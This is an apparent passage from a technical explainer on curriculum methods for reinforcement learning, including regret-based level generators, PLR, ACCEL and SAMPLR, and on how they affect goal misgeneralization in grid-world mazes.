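| Maze | Best return | Success rate p | Uniform sampling | Current return (choose lowest) | Regret (choose highest) | Learnability p(1 − p) (choose highest) |
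|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: already mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: impossible | 0 | 0 | 25% | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| C: rarely solved | 1.0 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.09 |
| D: solved half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.25** |

Uniform sampling, the rule behind domain randomization, uses half of the training on mazes A and B, where the mouse cannot improve. Choosing the maze with the lowest return is worse because it always selects the impossible one. Choosing the maze with the highest regret selects C, where the mouse falls furthest short of what it could achieve.

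Learnability selects maze D. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies this score for tasks that reward only reaching a goal. It treats p as the chance of a success that the agent can learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement, so their product estimates the expected gain from practice. Maze C offers more room for improvement than maze D, but the mouse succeeds there only once in ten attempts. Because the score is symmetrical, a maze that the mouse solves 90% of the time gets 0.09, the same as maze C, despite having far smaller regret.

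### PAIRED

Computing regret requires the best policy for each level, which developers normally don't have. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used a second agent as a substitute. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, the antagonist is the second agent, and the generator builds the levels. In a maze task, one round of training goes as follows:

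1. The generator builds a maze. It places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times, separately.
3. PAIRED estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Three updates follow. The protagonist's update aims to lower the estimated regret, while the antagonist's and the generator's updates aim to raise it.

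Neither agent can affect the other's return, so each can improve its score only by doing better in the maze. The generator does well only if it finds a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If the maze is impossible, both agents get 0 and so does the generator.

Regret also favors starting with easy mazes, provided that faster solutions earn more. With a discount of 1% per step, cheese ten steps away is worth about 0.90 and cheese fifty steps away about 0.61. If the protagonist fails in both mazes and the antagonist solves both by the shortest route, the shorter maze has the higher regret. Once the protagonist masters the short mazes, the generator has to build harder ones to earn any reward. This produces an adaptive curriculum without anyone specifying what makes a maze difficult.

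Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a generator trained to minimize the agent's return. Only PAIRED's training mazes kept requiring longer solution paths. The researchers then tested the agents in unseen mazes that a person had designed to be challenging, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run.

| Test maze | Domain randomization | Lowest return | PAIRED |
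|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. PAIRED still failed most of the time, but it sometimes solved mazes that domain randomization never solved. In a second experiment, the generator applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. A generator trained to minimize the robot's return made the task impossible once its forces were strong enough, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible.

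### The equilibrium guarantee

PAIRED comes with a theoretical guarantee that concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three networks reach such an equilibrium and the antagonist and generator are together making their best response to it. In symbols, the protagonist's policy is one that achieves

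min over π of [ max over θ of regret(π, θ) ]

In that case, no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. The proof treats the antagonist and the generator as one player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss, and applies a standard theorem about such two-player games.

A minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if two further conditions hold. First, a single policy must be able to solve them all. Second, the returns for success must vary by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and so must the returns for failure. If failures earn 0 and successes earn between 0.6 and 1, the second condition holds, because successes vary by 0.4 and the gap is 0.6. If a slow success earns only 0.3, the condition fails, because successes vary by 0.7 and the gap is 0.3. The policy may then fail on some solvable levels, because failing where success earns only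 0.3 adds little regret.

The guarantee applies only if training converges, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. Developers usually stop training after a fixed number of steps, when the agents may be far from equilibrium. The guarantee also does not limit how large the remaining regret is. If no policy does well everywhere, even the smallest possible worst-case regret may be high.

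### Replaying and editing levels

A generator like PAIRED's is hard to train because it places dozens of objects before it gets any feedback on the maze. Prioritized level replay (PLR) avoids this problem by choosing among levels that an ordinary program produces at random. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the original version, which scores each level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates, which are its predictions of the return still to come. These errors should be largest on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where its results vary, and small on levels that it always solves or always fails.

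At the start of each episode, PLR either draws a new level or replays an old one. The chance of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_stale(i)

The first term favours levels with high scores. In its simplest version, a level's chance of being replayed is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so three levels would have chances of 55%, 27% and 18%. The second term favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two terms. With 200 training levels per game, PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 video games.

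Value error is not the same as regret, and the original PLR had no guarantee like PAIRED's. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, replaced the score with estimates of regret and analysed what happens at equilibrium. Suppose that a share s of the training levels have the highest regret available and the rest are random. The policy's worst-case regret then exceeds the minimum by at most

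2 × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × (1 − s)

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the levels are random, this limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The limit falls to 0.2 if 10% are random, and to zero only if none are. Jiang and colleagues therefore changed PLR so that the agent plays new random levels only to score them, not to learn from them. This version, robust PLR, learned from less data but did better than the original on unseen mazes and racetracks.

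PLR can replay only what random generation happens to produce, and in a large space of possible levels, few random ones are at the right difficulty. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this with ACCEL, which edits levels that have already proved useful:

1. **Score.** Draw a new level, let the agent play it without learning, and estimate the regret.
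2. **Store.** Keep the level if its score is high enough.
3. **Replay.** Choose a stored level and train the agent on it.
4. **Edit.** Make a few random changes to that level, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
5. **Rescore.** Let the agent play the edited level without learning, and store it if the estimated regret is high.

ACCEL assumes that slightly different levels have similar regret. If so, editing one useful level can produce many others, and small edits can add up to mazes that random generation would almost never produce. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms, and its training mazes ended up with many more walls and longer solution paths than the other methods' mazes. ACCEL's guarantee is the same as robust PLR's and also depends on reaching equilibrium.

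Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on unseen, human-designed mazes after 20,000 policy updates (about 350 million steps). ACCEL's aggregate success rate was close to 100%, while robust PLR, the next best method, was below 80%. The aggregate is an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, so ACCEL could score almost 100% and still fail badly in some mazes or training runs.

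Not all later comparisons reproduce this ranking. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat different mazes and ten training runs per method, and found that the original PLR was the strongest existing method, with an interquartile mean of 80.8%. Rutherford and colleagues found that most methods performed about equally on human-designed mazes. The experiments used different scores and training lengths, which may explain the disagreement. The 2022 result shows that editing levels can help a great deal, but not that editing usually beats replay alone.

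### How well the estimates track regret

The equilibrium guarantee and the four-maze table both use true regret, but the methods must estimate it. PAIRED's estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If the antagonist never solves maze C, the estimated regret there is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, while the true regret is 0.9. The generator would then favor maze D, or any other maze that the antagonist can solve more often than the protagonist can.

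PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist and usually use one of two scores that Jiang and colleagues proposed. Positive value loss averages how much the agent's results exceed its predictions during an episode, counting shortfalls as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the return the agent now predicts from the highest return it has achieved on the level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still describes these two as typical choices for PLR.

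Both scores depend on the accuracy of the agent's predictions. The mouse always solves maze A, so its highest return there is 1.0. A correct prediction would also be 1.0, giving a score of 0. But if the mouse can't see the cheese from the start, it may predict only 0.7. Maximum Monte Carlo then gives the mastered maze a score of 0.3. In a maze the mouse has never solved, the highest return so far is 0, so the score stays low even if the true regret is large.

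Rutherford and colleagues measured how much this matters with a simulated robot that navigates by laser distance readings. For an agent trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. When a level is solvable and the only outcomes are success and failure, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good estimate of regret should fall too. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and showed no correlation with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often ranked alongside levels the agent was still learning. PLR would therefore spend much of its training on levels the agent could already solve.

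This analysis covers one trained agent in one environment. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor prediction when the agent sees only a small part of its surroundings, so the estimates may work better in environments where the agent can see everything.

A further experiment suggests that regret itself is a good target. An agent trained on the solvable levels where it had the highest failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret when every success earns about the same. This matched the paper's own learnability method, and no other method did. When unsolvable levels were included, the same score performed poorly because it favoured them.

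Their method, sampling for learnability, picks levels without using the agent's predictions. By default, it regularly runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). Half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. To evaluate the method, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones where each agent did worst, and retested it on those. This is a more direct test of robustness than a dozen human-designed mazes. Sampling for learnability did better on these worst cases than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in both robot navigation and standard mazes. However, it needs many extra episodes and works only for tasks with a clear success or failure.

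### Newer scores

Researchers have since tried to improve or replace these estimates. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) scores a level by adding a second term to positive value loss, the error of a model trained to predict what will happen next in the level. They reason that an agent may also fall short because it misjudges how the level works. They also favour levels that seem to make other levels easier for the agent.

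After 10,000 updates, this method's average success rate on 12 unseen mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it took about 6% more computing time. The method is sensitive to the balance between its terms, and average success fell from 70% to 7% when Cho and colleagues gave the prediction errors 100 times their usual weight. A level can be unpredictable even if the agent is already doing as well as possible there, so the prediction-error term could recreate group DRO's problem with noisy groups.

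Yuan and colleagues abandon regret and score a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters. For one small update that follows the gradient exactly, the improvement on the level is approximately

(size of the parameter change)² ÷ step size

A large change then indicates a large improvement. Practical training algorithms don't meet this condition exactly, and Yuan and colleagues present the derivation only as motivation. In their maze comparison, the method's interquartile mean was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for PLR. Its lead was smaller in Craftax, a much more complex game, where the uncertainty ranges of the best methods overlapped. The method doesn't seek the highest regret, so the equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply to it.

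Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, keep regret as the target but estimate it from missed opportunities. Suppose the mouse expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze. It reaches a junction where it expects 0.9, then takes a wrong turn. If the same moves always have the same result and the predictions are accurate, the mouse could have repeated its steps to the junction and expected 0.9 from there. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Positive value loss would not count the wrong turn, because it includes only results better than expected.

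The new estimate improved both PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes, and the improvement was larger in mazes with a key and a locked door. Few of these mazes require the key when generated at random, so a method has to pick out the ones that do. PLR did extremely poorly there with the two older estimates and much better with the new one. Sampling for learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues got the best results by combining the new estimate with a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it. This generator gets feedback on each part of the maze instead of a single reward at the end. It took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, but its advantage grew with maze size.

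Predictions that are too optimistic could still give an impossible maze a high score. Mead and colleagues prevent this by setting the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. Learnability also gives these levels a score of zero, since p(1 − p) is zero when p is zero. Both methods therefore give the same score to a maze where the cheese is out of reach and a maze where the mouse could reach the cheese but always runs to the corner. The true regret is 0 in the first maze and 1 in the second.

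## Whether failure-seeking generators remove proxy goals

A generator that selects for high regret should keep choosing mazes where the cheese is away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for cheese. The most direct test of this idea so far is by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used both proofs and experiments.

### Levels that separate the two goals

They classify a level by how well a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal would do on the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A maze with walled-off cheese is non-distinguishing too, because every policy scores zero on the true goal.

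A level is C-distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best return on the true goal. One such policy is enough because a mouse on its way to the corner may happen to run over the cheese. A mouse that pursues the corner perfectly has no incentive to change, however many non-distinguishing levels it trains on.

The danger arises when distinguishing levels make up a smaller share of training (α) than of deployment (β). Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

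### The two theorems

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorems apply to any policy whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best.

The first theorem concerns average return over a fixed mixture, the quantity domain randomization maximizes. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

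For example, the corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese in 1 of 100 training mazes, so its average shortfall is 0.01, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing, meaning that going to the corner misses the cheese, its average shortfall there is 0.9.

If distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, a policy within ε of the best average can fall short by at most ε/α on those levels. Doubling that share therefore halves the limit. The table uses ε = 0.02.

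| Distinguishing share of training | Corner-seeker's average shortfall | Acceptable? | Largest average shortfall allowed on distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | Yes | 1 (no limit) |
| 1% | 0.01 | Yes | 1 (no limit) |
| 10% | 0.10 | No | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | No | 0.04 |

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever α and β are. The proof has three steps:

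1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy could take the best route in every maze. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. An acceptable policy then has a regret of at most ε in its worst maze.
3. Its average regret over any mixture of mazes, including the deployment mixture, can't be larger than its regret in the worst one.

The corner-seeker from the example has a regret of 1 in a distinguishing maze, fifty times the tolerance. A regret-maximizing generator would choose such mazes every time, even if they made up only a millionth of the original mixture. If the generator always finds levels within 0.05 of the highest regret, rather than the highest itself, the guarantee loosens only from 0.02 to 0.07.

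The first theorem shows that a misgeneralizing policy would be acceptable, but leaves open whether training would find it. The second covers every acceptable policy, but its standard is much harder to meet: a policy that falls short by 0.02 on average can still fail completely in rare mazes, while one that falls short by 0.02 in the worst maze must play almost perfectly in all of them. Under the second theorem, avoiding the wrong goal becomes a matter of optimizing well enough to meet that standard, and only experiments can show whether real training methods do.

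The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see which level it is in. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse has time to try only one side. The best it can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5 in each maze. A policy that is needlessly bad in other levels, with a regret of up to 0.5, then has the same worst-case regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how training can then stall because the generator keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further.

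### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. The agent always sees the whole grid.

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is the top-left corner. In distinguishing levels the cheese can be anywhere.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The proxy is a dish. Most training levels put the cheese on it, while distinguishing levels place the two separately. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets nothing.
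- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The proxy is collecting keys for their own sake. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key is worth fetching. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so most keys are a waste of time.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 0.001% to 10%, and added runs with no distinguishing levels and runs with only distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL. ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point, but in the main experiments they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

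Both adaptive methods ran with two measures of regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the current policy's average return. The exact measure finds the best possible return with an algorithm that solves the level. The estimated measure substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. Exact regret is available only because these worlds are simple enough to solve, so results with the estimate are a better guide to what developers could do now.

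| World | Share at which domain randomization learned the true goal | ACCEL with exact regret | ACCEL with estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | Held at every positive share tested | Held at some shares where domain randomization failed |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Held at every positive share tested | Held at some shares where domain randomization failed |
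| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Held at every positive share tested | Did worse than domain randomization |

Below those shares, agents trained with domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels but scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the wrong goal.

ACCEL's result with exact regret is striking because, when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing, a run of 200 million steps with 256 new mazes per round would generate only about 16 of them. ACCEL could store these levels and make edited copies. Robust PLR could only replay them, and it was less robust, especially with estimated regret. Even so, in Cheese in the Corner every adaptive method learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share domain randomization needed.

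Training for longer, a simpler way to give an agent more experience of rare levels, helped much less. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing at a 0.1% share of rare levels when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, they were still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most of the adaptive methods were after 200 million. However, the adaptive methods took about twice as long as domain randomization for the same number of steps.

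Generators that targeted the lowest return instead of the highest regret, and so counted failure of any kind, didn't work. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes they stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary mazes. The resulting agents did poorly even with the cheese in its usual place.

The successful methods also left gaps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice in one maze layout with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Mice trained with more advanced methods generally got the cheese in more positions, but some still failed in others. A high average over distinguishing levels can hide these failures.

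### Why estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests

The regret estimate depends on the agent having done well on a level at least once. In the two cheese worlds, a mouse that wanders a little will sometimes reach the cheese by chance. After one such success, the highest return is close to 1, and if the mouse usually fails, the estimated regret is also close to 1.

Luck is less useful in Keys and Chests, because a high return in a distinguishing level requires finding several of the few chests in time, while the mouse is busy collecting keys. Suppose the best possible result in such a level is three chests, but the mouse has opened exactly one on every attempt. Its true regret is 2, ignoring discounting, but its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0. In an ordinary level full of chests, the same mouse may average two and once have opened three. Its true and estimated regret there are both 1. The generator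 would choose the ordinary level, although the mouse's true regret is higher in the distinguishing level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility then became a disadvantage. ACCEL makes new levels by editing those that score highly, so a biased score fills the store with the wrong levels faster than replay alone would. With exact regret, the same method was reliable in the same world, so the problem lay in the regret estimate and not in the minimax regret objective.

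### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the platform game Langosco and colleagues used, randomizing 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. Domain randomization needed five times that share in two of the grid worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that 2% prevented the failure in CoinRun, but it probably didn't prevent it completely, because Langosco and colleagues reported that further randomization helped. They didn't test smaller positive shares.

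The strength of the training pressure doesn't explain the difference, because weaker pressure was enough in CoinRun. *CoinRun* (2023), a study of the same game, found that an agent trained only with the coin at the right still got it in 59% of levels with random coin positions, often presumably by running into it on the way. If randomized levels make up 2% of training, such an agent misses the coin in at most 41% of them and so loses at most about 0.8% of the available reward. A corner-seeker that never finds displaced cheese loses 10% when a tenth of the mazes are distinguishing.

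How easily the network picks up each goal may matter more. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish prominent by encoding its position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position only once. When they encoded both once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares, so the 1% figure for that world depends partly on this design choice. CoinRun also used a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so agents could meet the same randomized levels repeatedly, whereas domain randomization in the grid worlds drew new levels for each round.

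The kind of variation also matters, and its effect differs between environments. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of every CoinRun level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. A developer therefore can't assume that a percentage that works in one environment will work in another. An adaptive generator is useful partly because it doesn't need a preset percentage, provided that its regret scores are good.

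### Distinguishing levels must be within reach

A generator can choose only levels that its program can produce. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, robust PLR had none to replay and ACCEL's restricted edits couldn't make any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested edits that moved the cheese at random, or switched levels between having many keys and having many chests. With these edits, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels.

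This success required someone to make the cheese's position adjustable. Developers can use the method without knowing the proxy, but the space of levels must contain cases where the proxy fails. If a simulator can vary the walls and starting points but always places the cheese in the corner, every maze it can make is non-distinguishing. A corner-seeking mouse then has zero regret in all of them, and the second theorem covers only shifts among those mazes.

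With adaptive training, developers therefore no longer have to decide how often each feature should vary, because the generator can make rare variations common. The invariance argument still requires them to make the right features variable.

### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward in distinguishing levels is correct. They didn't test what happens when it is wrong, but we can make a prediction from the definitions.

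Suppose one maze in a thousand contains a yellow floor tile that the reward program wrongly counts as cheese. In those mazes, the program gives a reward of 1 for reaching the tile and 0 for reaching the real cheese. A mouse that has learned the intended goal earns 0 there, and its measured regret is 1. Under domain randomization, the error lowers this mouse's average reward by only 0.001, so training would do little to change its behavior. A regret-maximizing generator would concentrate on the tile mazes until the mouse went to the tile.

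The second theorem does not prevent this, because the "true goal" in its proof is whatever reward the training uses. It guarantees a policy that scores nearly as well as possible on that reward, including any mistakes in it. Better generators would make the problem worse, since a generator that can find rare levels with high regret can also find rare mistakes in the reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, where the agent scores poorly on the training reward, from misspecified reward, where it behaves in an unintended way and scores well. In this example, adaptive training would replace the first failure with the second.

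Random errors are less dangerous, at least in theory. If a maze gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin flip whatever the mouse does, every policy averages 0.5. The true regret is therefore 0, and a generator using the true regret would not select the maze. This is an advantage over group DRO, which gives more weight to groups whose labels are wrong at random. But the regret estimate used in the grid worlds would lose this advantage, because the highest return on the maze is 1 and the average stays at 0.5, so the estimate stays at 0.5 however long the mouse trains.

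The levels the generator selects could also help a developer find such an error, but only if someone looks at them before trusting the reward. A store of levels that fills up with yellow tiles is easier to notice than one strange maze in a thousand.

### The blind spot of learnability

Sampling for learnability, Rutherford and colleagues' method, ranks levels not by regret but by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted the same score in 2026. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that nobody had studied the score's effect on goal misgeneralization. They expect it to help to the extent that it selects distinguishing levels for training.

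A failure-seeking generator may often not remove proxy goals, because the score is 0 in any maze where the mouse always misses the cheese. The table compares three measures for distinguishing mazes where success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The estimated regret assumes that the mouse's past attempts include a success whenever p is above 0.

| Mouse's success rate in the maze | True regret | Estimated regret | Learnability |
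|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Neither estimated regret nor learnability flags a maze that the mouse has never solved. After the first lucky success, estimated regret ranks the maze near the top, while learnability still ranks it near the bottom. This difference may be why estimated regret worked in the cheese worlds, so those results may not hold for learnability.

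Learnability could even do worse than domain randomization. By default, half of the training in Rutherford and colleagues' method uses the 1,000 highest-scoring of 5,000 random levels, and the other half uses new random levels. Suppose 1% of random levels are distinguishing and the mouse always fails in them. Then about 50 of the 5,000 levels are distinguishing, and all score 0. If at least 1,000 other levels have positive scores, the method selects none of the 50. Distinguishing levels then appear only in the random half of training, so their overall share falls from 1% to 0.5%.

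Accidental success makes this less severe, but an average success rate can overstate how much. CoinRun's 59% would give a learnability of 0.24, almost the maximum. But the score applies to individual levels, so if the agent always hits the coin in 59% of levels and never does in the rest, every level scores 0. The blind spot is smaller if the agent's behaviour varies enough for it to succeed only sometimes in the same level. It is probably also smaller early in training, before the mouse has a firm habit of going to the corner. Running learnability scoring in the three grid worlds could settle the matter.

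### Agent training or adaptive sampling

The proof of the second theorem doesn't require the policy to act in an environment. It still works if the policy is a classifier, the levels are groups of images and the return is accuracy, as long as a single classifier can achieve the best possible accuracy on every group. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) studies the same kind of objective for supervised learning, where the test distribution is an unknown reweighting of the training data.

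The argument about averages carries over just as easily. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to predict what human drivers do. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to hitting a rare hazard that human drivers always avoid. Under the usual loss, this adds about 0.69 each time the hazard appears. If the hazard appears once in 10,000 situations, the average loss rises by only 0.00007, and slightly better predictions on empty roads can outweigh that. The paper proposes replacing the single average with many separate requirements, each with its own data and pass mark, so that success on one can't make up for failure on another. During training, the learner may choose which requirement to draw its next example from. The framework covers both classifiers and agents.

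The experiments also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the mixture of training levels. Once about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, agents trained with domain randomization learned the true goal in all three worlds without any adaptation. Similarly, on Waterbirds, sampling all groups equally gave most of the benefit of group DRO. The generator adds the ability to find distinguishing levels without anyone labelling them.

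Creating new levels or training examples depends on having a simulator that can produce new cases along with correct answers or rewards, whether the learner is an agent or a classifier. A graphics program could draw and correctly label pictures of cows on beaches as easily as a maze program can move cheese. Developers of agents often have such a simulator, while wildlife biologists with a fixed set of photographs don't.

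One difference does come from agent training. When a classifier mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel, the label gives the right answer, so training can correct the mistake even if the classifier has never got such a picture right. A mouse that runs to the corner and misses the cheese gets a reward of 0, which does not show where the cheese was or how to reach it. If the generator chooses that maze again, it helps only if the mouse sometimes tries something else and succeeds. Even a generator that measures regret exactly can keep choosing a maze that the mouse keeps failing and never learns from.

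## When a shifted training distribution changes the best policy

A generator that looks for failures makes rare levels common. This did no harm in the three grid worlds, where the mouse sees the whole maze and can find the best route however rare the maze is. An agent that can't see everything has to guess, and a good guess depends on how common each possibility is. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adaptive curriculum can make those guesses worse. They call the mismatch between training levels and deployment levels curriculum-induced covariate shift.

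### The icy road

Their example is a self-driving car on roads that sometimes have ice the car can't see. Suppose the car chooses one speed for each trip, with these invented payoffs:

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive fast** | 10 | −50 |
| **Drive slowly** | 6 | 6 |

If a fraction p of trips are icy, driving fast earns an average of

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

Driving slowly always earns 6, so driving fast is better when p is below 4/60, or about 6.7%.

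Suppose 5% of real trips are icy, and on real roads driving fast earns 7 per trip on average while driving slowly earns 6. If a curriculum makes half of the training trips icy, driving fast earns an average of −20 in training, so the car learns to drive slowly. It then earns 1 less per trip on real roads. The training reward doesn't reveal this loss, because driving slowly is the best policy for the training mixture.

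In this example, even a smaller shift, from 5% to 7% icy trips, is enough to change the best speed. If only 1% of real trips were icy, a curriculum could include icy trips at six times their real rate without changing the best speed.

The equilibrium guarantee for regret-seeking methods doesn't prevent this loss. Driving fast has a regret of 56 on ice, and driving slowly has a regret of 4 on a dry road. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret drives fast on one trip in 15, which gives a regret of about 3.7 on either road. At the true frequency of ice it earns about 6.07, less than the 7 from always driving fast. Minimax regret ignores frequencies by design, which is useful when a developer doesn't know them, but a developer who does can get a higher average reward by using them.

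### When reweighting is harmless

Jiang and colleagues derive a condition under which changing the mixture of levels leaves the best policy unchanged. Let τ be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The value of continuing with policy π is proportional to

Σ P(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ)

where the sum runs over levels θ. The curriculum changes only P(θ), the frequency of each level. If the history fits just one level, the sum has one term, and changing P(θ) rescales the value of every policy equally. A car that can see ice should drive slowly on ice and fast on dry roads, whatever the mixture. The curriculum must also include every level that can occur in deployment.

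Reweighting training levels can do harm when it changes the frequency of an aleatoric parameter, a level parameter that the agent cannot determine from its observations by the time it must act. The best action must also depend on that parameter, and the shift must be large enough to change which action has the highest expected return. A parameter can stop being aleatoric as the agent observes more. For example, a self-driving car may detect ice when its wheels slip.

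A partial clue reduces the harm. Suppose the car has a thermometer that shows freezing temperatures on 90% of icy trips and 20% of dry ones (these numbers are also invented).

| Thermometer | Chance of ice, 5% of trips icy | Chance of ice, 50% of trips icy |
|---|---|---|
| **Freezing** | 19% | 82% |
| **Above freezing** | 0.7% | 11% |

In freezing weather, the car should drive slowly under either mixture. Above freezing, it should drive fast on real roads, but it learns to drive slowly from the curriculum because 11% is above the 6.7% break-even point.

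By the same reasoning, if the mouse runs to the corner when it can't see the cheese, it may be following a proxy goal or making a good guess. Suppose the mouse could see only a few squares around it, and the cheese were in the corner in 99 out of 100 mazes, in both training and deployment. Checking the corner first would then be a sensible way to look for cheese. A generator that kept putting the cheese elsewhere could train away this habit and make the mouse slower in most mazes.

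The condition concerns the best possible policy, but a real network can perform worse after a shift, even one it can observe. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that trained on easier problems, then switched to competition questions. Its reward on the hard problems kept rising, but its accuracy on normal problems fell significantly. The model could read each problem, so a hidden parameter probably doesn't explain the drop.

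### SAMPLR

The simplest correction is to stop the generator from setting the hidden parameter. The generator still chooses the shape of the road, but the simulator draws the ice at its true frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It keeps the car's estimate of how likely ice is accurate, but the car gets little practice on ice.

Their own method, SAMPLR, lets the generator choose icy roads and corrects what the car learns from them. It builds on robust PLR, which trains only on replayed levels. In their driving experiment, each training step on a replayed track works as follows:

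1. Copy the exact physical state of the car into a second simulator.
2. Estimate how common ice is on this track, starting from the true frequencies and updating on the stretches that the car has already crossed.
3. In the second simulator, redraw the ice on the rest of the track at the estimated rate.
4. Let the car choose an action, carry it out in the second simulator, and record the reward and the next state.
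5. Use these results, instead of those from the original track, to update the policy and the track's regret score.

The amount of ice in the experiment varies from track to track and averages 6.25%. At the start of any track, the car therefore learns from a road with about that much ice, even if the generator has picked a very icy one. If 10 of the first 20 stretches are icy, the estimated share of ice on the rest rises to about 31%. The car thus learns to handle a very icy track after it has encountered a lot of ice, but doesn't learn to expect such a track from the start.

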